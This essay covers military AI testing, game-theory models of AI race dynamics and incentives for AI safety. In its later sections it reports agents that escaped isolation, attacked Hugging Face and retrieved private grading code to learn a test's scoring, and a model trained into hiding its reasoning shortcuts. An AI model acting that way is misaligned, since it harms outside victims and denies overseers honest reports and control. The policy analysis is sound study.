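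Carchidi cites Mary Cummings, who wants to ban generative AI (the kind behind chatbots) from any control of weapons. She argues that drones went through 30 years of military research before wide use, and generative AI went through none. Her argument applies much less to a small program that only recognises vehicles, because testers can at least list what it is supposed to do.

AI can also make a weapon more reliable. An FPV drone often loses its radio link near the ground, just before it hits. If software can steer it for the last few hundred metres, jamming matters less. The Ukrainian official who gave the 30–50% hit rate predicted a rate of about 80% for drones with AI guidance. An army losing a third of its drones to jammers may reasonably accept some new and poorly understood failures to reduce those losses.

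### What the Pentagon rewards

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut from 94 people to about 46, saying this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still test their own weapons, but Congress created the office because it didn't want to rely on them alone. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told commanders to worry more about moving too slowly than about imperfect AI.

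Ukraine provides the best case for this policy. If the enemy will find an answer to a weapon within a year, a long test programme may produce a dependable weapon that is already obsolete. Say a weapon stays useful for $T$ months and hits with probability $p_0$ if the army fields it at once. Testing and repair would take $t$ months and raise the probability to $p_1$. With a steady rate of fire, waiting gives more hits only if

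$$p_1(T-t) > p_0T, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad t < T\left(1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

If a weapon has a useful life of 12 months, raising its hit rate from 40% to 60% is worth a delay of up to four months, and raising it from 10% to 60% is worth up to ten. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to skip slow refinements but a weak one to skip quick tests that catch gross faults, such as Lockwood's test with a fishing net. The argument for speed is also weaker in peacetime, because the enemy can't adapt to a weapon it hasn't faced.

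Anduril has adopted a version of the Pentagon's argument that an "85 percent solution" today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. That may well be right for a drone that misses a tank 15% of the time, but 85% accuracy would be far too low for telling soldiers from civilians. The formula above leaves out civilian harm because it includes only hits on the enemy.

In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over the company's refusal to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that existing models were not reliable enough for this, although such weapons might eventually be needed. The company also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either, but insisted on the right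 to use the models for any lawful purpose and moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon's position had some logic, since an army can't easily plan around a supplier that may withhold permission. But in this case the maker warned of its product's limits and the buyer punished it, whereas usually the buyer complains that a weapon is unreliable and the maker defends it. Other suppliers may conclude that such warnings cost them business.

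There is little public evidence of how China's military views the reliability of AI weapons. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts, many of whom worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. Journal articles may not reflect what commanders decide. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has less experience of its own to learn from, although one Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia was surely passing on its lessons to China.

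### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 included a strike on a school in the city of Minab, which killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps select targets. Newsweek reported in November that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with its help.

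It is not publicly known whether Maven contributed to this strike. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. He said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

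If the cause was old intelligence, every machine involved may have worked as designed, and the strike was a disaster because someone had put the wrong building on the target list. Speed makes such errors harder to catch. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people can check targets at once. If half a percent of the entries on such a list were out of date, there would be five wrong strikes a day.

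A torpedo that failed to explode hurt the navy that fired it, so its officers eventually forced a repair. The deaths in Minab did not make American forces less able to fight Iran, so pressure to find the cause has to come from investigators, courts, voters and the press. Without the Pentagon's findings, they can't tell whether to demand better software, more recent intelligence or more time for the people who approve strikes.

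## Race-to-the-bottom models of AI development, 2013–2026

A dud torpedo mainly hurts the navy that fires it. Most mathematical models of AI races instead deal with a disaster that would hurt every competitor, no matter who caused it. They are meant to explain why developers might cut back on safety to get ahead even though the disaster would hurt them too.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins.

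After that, only the winner's safety matters. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point will seldom change who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, it nearly always will.

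In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$ more to it than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

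$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The risk of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$, unless $\mu/(en)$ is more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. The risk rises with enmity ($e$) because winning matters more, and with the number of teams ($n$) because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by cutting its safety.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses

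$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. As long as $\mu$ is below $e(n-1)+1$, the risk of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(e(n-1)+1)}$$

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on how far the leader is ahead. A team that is $\Delta$ points behind can overtake only by being $\Delta$ less safe than the leader. That is worth doing if $s - \Delta$ is more than $s(1-e)$, or in other words if $s$ is more than $\Delta/e$. The leader therefore can't afford to be safer than $\Delta/e$. On average the lead is $\mu/(n+1)$, so for $\mu$ up to $e$ the risk is

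$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

The table applies these results to $\mu = 1$. (For $e = 0.5$, the last column needs a longer formula, because some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe.)

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
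| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These inputs are invented, so only the direction of the effects is meaningful. Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut back on safety.

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

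### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide each round whether to deploy a risky technology or wait, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology becomes perfectly safe. Before that, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. A state gets 0 if it wins and $-e$ if it loses, and both states get $-1$ if there is a disaster. Because $e$ is below 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster.

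Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are and how likely the laggard is to win. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But a hostile laggard with a fair chance of winning deploys the AI it already has. In one of the paper's examples, the same level of capability carries an 11% risk of disaster for a laggard and a 1% risk for a state one level further on. In such cases, catching up lowers the risk because the laggard no longer has to gamble.

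A behavioural experiment partly supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These results come from exploratory analyses, and a company may not behave like a person playing a game.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the total risk, because a state may deploy a somewhat safer technology when it would otherwise have waited. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may wait, and above 20% the leader may wait too. A large improvement in safety still reduces the total risk, as does any improvement to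 a technology that both states would deploy anyway.

The weapons in earlier sections mostly harmed their owners when they failed. In the version of this model where a disaster hurts only the state that deploys, states still take excessive risks because the prize for winning can be worth it. Stafford and colleagues mention that flying accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military rushed from biplanes to jets.

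### Newer models

The bleakest result is from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. If a disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first, a developer faces the same expected loss whether it or its rival goes first, so the loss cancels out of the comparison and only the prize matters. This result depends heavily on assuming that caution doesn't lower the chance of disaster. If a year of extra work would halve that chance, the size of the disaster would matter a great deal.

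Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which waiting does help. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, up to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$ below 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at a rate $\alpha-\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the benefit of a firm's own progress and $\beta$ the harm from its rival's. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$. Both therefore do better by keeping pace if the rate of disaster $\lambda$ from racing satisfies

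$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

For example, if racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing is better once racing carries a risk of more than about 10% a year. But that alone doesn't stop a firm from racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, and that only pacing can persist when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

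Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, since a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, but the teams in their model cannot respond to a rival's actions. Real AI developers can, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's argument for openness more relevant to them.

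In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to lose by it on average. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm might sincerely ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

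*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage causes firms to release too early, but that rivalry can also make firms wait so they can learn from a competitor's experience.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. If only one company slows down, the others slow only part of the way.

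The 75% is a scenario assumption, not an estimate, and Gan also tries 25%. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the assumed racing speed. The model can therefore show how much a common rule might help if real companies race this hard, but not whether they do.

### When cutting safety makes the product worse

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, so cutting safety always brings the team closer to winning. Stafford and colleagues consider only cases in which deploying a more capable version never lowers a state's chance of winning. Gan leaves sales to customers out of the companies' payoff. None of these models includes the possibility that a developer loses the race because it skipped its tests and its product doesn't work.

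The weapons cases challenge that assumption. The American navy saved time and money on testing the Mark 14 torpedo, which then often failed to sink ships and had faults that hid one another. The assumption is more plausible if "safety" in the AI models means only precautions against a catastrophe, which may well slow a developer down without improving its product. However, a developer's tests usually serve both to prevent catastrophe and to improve the product, and competition may reward one purpose much more than the other.

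In a hypothetical example, two rivals each choose one of three designs, and a design's expected result is its capability times the probability that it works.

| Design | Capability | Probability that it works | Expected result | Risk of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 100 | 30% | 30 | 2% |
| Tested | 80 | 70% | 56 | 2% |
| Safest | 70 | 72% | 50.4 | None |

Testing lowers capability by a fifth, but the tested design is still almost twice as good as the rushed one. Rivalry therefore favours assurance here, as long as the developer knows how often each design works. Officials who had seen only a couple of good test shots might believe that the rushed design worked 90% of the time, so they would expect 90 from it and choose it.

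Suppose each side loses 200 in a disaster. A side that switches from the tested design to the safest one gives up 5.6 but reduces its own expected disaster losses by only 4 (2% of 200), so it keeps the tested design. But the switch would reduce the two sides' combined expected losses by 8, which is more than 5.6, so both would be better off if both switched. The next table shows one side's result after subtracting the expected losses from disasters that either side might cause.

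| | Rival builds the tested design | Rival builds the safest design |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the tested design | 48 | 52 |
| Builds the safest design | 46.4 | 50.4 |

Whatever the rival does, a side gains 1.6 by choosing the tested design, so both end up with 48 when they could have had 50.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which supporters of racing often see in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that AI fits this model, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The example supports the first point, because a side that gave up less than 4 by choosing the safest design would choose it without any agreement.

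Making the owner pay for harm to others would also work. In the example, the owner would have to expect to pay at least 80 of the rival's loss of 200, because 2% of 80 is the missing 1.6. If courts held the owner responsible only half the time, they would have to charge at least 160.

### Does talk of a race weaken testing?

Work from outside economics suggests that people may cut safety because they believe they are in a race, whether or not one exists. Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military AI was not an arms race in the usual sense, since by one estimate it took only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. But officials who feared losing a race might still skip tests.

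According to Scharre, even a slow bureaucracy can take shortcuts. The F-35 took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. Scharre advises governments to avoid talk of an AI arms race because such talk may tempt rivals to take shortcuts too.

Talk of an AI race is common. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins", and reports that members of Congress cite competition with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly.

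It is harder to show that this talk causes bad testing. Neither of Scharre's aircraft examples had a rival close behind it. Scharre also mentions that American submarines have had far fewer accidents than Soviet and Russian ones because of their strict procedures. Both navies were in the same rivalry, so an armed force can evidently compete hard and still keep its standards.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, point out that American engineers worked out how to set acceptable levels of risk during a nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had helped build the first atomic bombs, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

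Safety engineers still use such numbers. The strictest of the four levels the paper lists allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. As with missile parts, showing this by testing alone would take a very large number of trials.

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping such limits. A "safety case" traditionally means a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for one particular use. Companies now apply the term to claims like "the model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe," without giving a probability or a setting. Khlaaf and West say companies use the supposed race with China as an excuse for this.

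They are right that a general test is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a particular military use. An aviation regulator approves a specific aircraft design, and good results on puzzles don't show that a model can identify targets. But the Cold War record is worse than they suggest, because the United States fielded warheads that didn't work and took decades to fit modern safety devices to many others. Companies would also have commercial reasons to prefer loose standards even if China had no AI industry.

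Khlaaf and West also treat many of the industry's worries about AI systems acting on their own as speculative. That view looked more reasonable in 2025 than it does now. In July 2026, AI agents attacked an outside company during a test, before anyone had chosen a use for them, so a safety case for one finished product would not have covered the attack.

### What customers notice

AI companies in 2026 do have strong reasons to fix some faults. A customer whose chatbot invents facts can see the mistake, knows who made the model and can switch to a competitor. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects a company that solved this problem to gain a substantial advantage, partly because banks and other cautious customers would then use AI for more important work. Competition should therefore make companies invest heavily in preventing such errors. (Trout works for a company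 that insures AI.)

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models this more carefully and finds that it matters who bears the cost. Suppose several travel agencies use the same company's language model, and it gives their customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. But the language model's developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

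Customers do much less to prevent harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images that people make with AI without the subject's consent. The victims never bought the product, so they can't punish its maker by buying from a competitor.

Trout gave a more extreme example in December 2025, in which a model escapes to other computers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. In a partly similar incident seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

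The attack's victims were not OpenAI's customers, so the company had little direct market incentive to prevent it. It still had some incentive, because by its own account five agents also ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. Better control of the agents would have helped both OpenAI and outsiders, just as a fuze that leaves fewer unexploded shells helps both its user and others. But the benefit to OpenAI might not justify all the precautions that outsiders would want.

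Hidden faults are a separate problem, because even the developer may not see them. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Newport made a comparable mistake when it trusted a depth recorder that had nearly the same error as the torpedo.

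Google caught the problem because it had another way to detect shortcuts, and it cited the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. This is some evidence that companies don't always ignore faults their customers can't see. Still, a less careful company could sell a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its shortcuts, and buyers might even prefer it because the reasoning looks cleaner.

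Rare catastrophes would mostly hurt outsiders, and years may pass without one, so a company that prevents them has little to show its customers. Trout argues that companies neglect these risks, citing reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous abilities.

### Making failure costly to the developer

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to contain their agents. But the court may take years to decide, and companies are setting their safety budgets now.

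Lawsuits also work badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. In 2025 Trout thought it plausible that a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt many AI start-ups. But he considered this a smaller problem than the race, and doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in reserve. He proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers. Such an insurer could raise a careless developer's premium before anything went wrong. He has a professional interest in the idea, and insurers would have very little data to base their prices on.

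State laws mostly make failures easier to see. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue, so it will hardly matter to them. The reports may matter more, because investors, customers and courts can respond to failures they might otherwise never hear about. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which might also find faults that the developer has missed.

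Common rules could solve the problem more directly. In the invented example, each side would accept the safest design if it could be sure that its rival would too. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the audits can lower the risk by increasing work on safety, but each company still has as much to gain from speed. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the model's chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

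In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a stronger proposal, calling for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards work before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their reason, which also appears in the race models, was that a company holding back alone can lose ground. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

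The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check. Pachocki suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to manipulate. The objection is serious because a company could formally comply with the rule and keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress suggests that inspectors would also need to see models before release.

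An agreement among American companies would leave out China, and no regulator can enforce an agreement between states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two countries might restrain themselves even without a regulator, as long as both considered the risk high enough and each could see what the other was doing.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

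People use AI every day, whereas most weapons sit in storage. If people use a chatbot a billion times a week, a fault that occurs once in a million uses will appear about a thousand times a week. American submarines fired fewer than 15,000 torpedoes in the entire Pacific war. Competition among AI companies should therefore expose ordinary faults much faster than war exposed faults in torpedoes, and companies can release a fix within days.

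However, daily use reveals only the faults it triggers. A model may behave well in a billion conversations but badly the first time it works with many copies of itself and has a network to attack.

The race models also assume that the winner keeps the prize. Naval competition had no fixed end, so a country with bad torpedoes could usually fix them and fight again. If the first company to build a very powerful AI gained a lasting lead, its customers would have no time to punish it for poor testing. If the lead lasted only a few months, the race would be more like an ordinary market, where reliable products win buyers back. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how long the lead would last, and the weapons cases can't settle that question.

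Some AI failures might also be impossible to repair. The German and American navies learned from their mistakes by losing battles, and they survived those losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so neither learns from it. A system that had escaped its developers' control might likewise resist correction. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel than torpedoes, since a warhead must never explode by accident and its designers can't wait for an accident to reveal a fault. Designers can learn from smaller failures, as OpenAI could after July, but a dangerous fault may not cause a small failure first.
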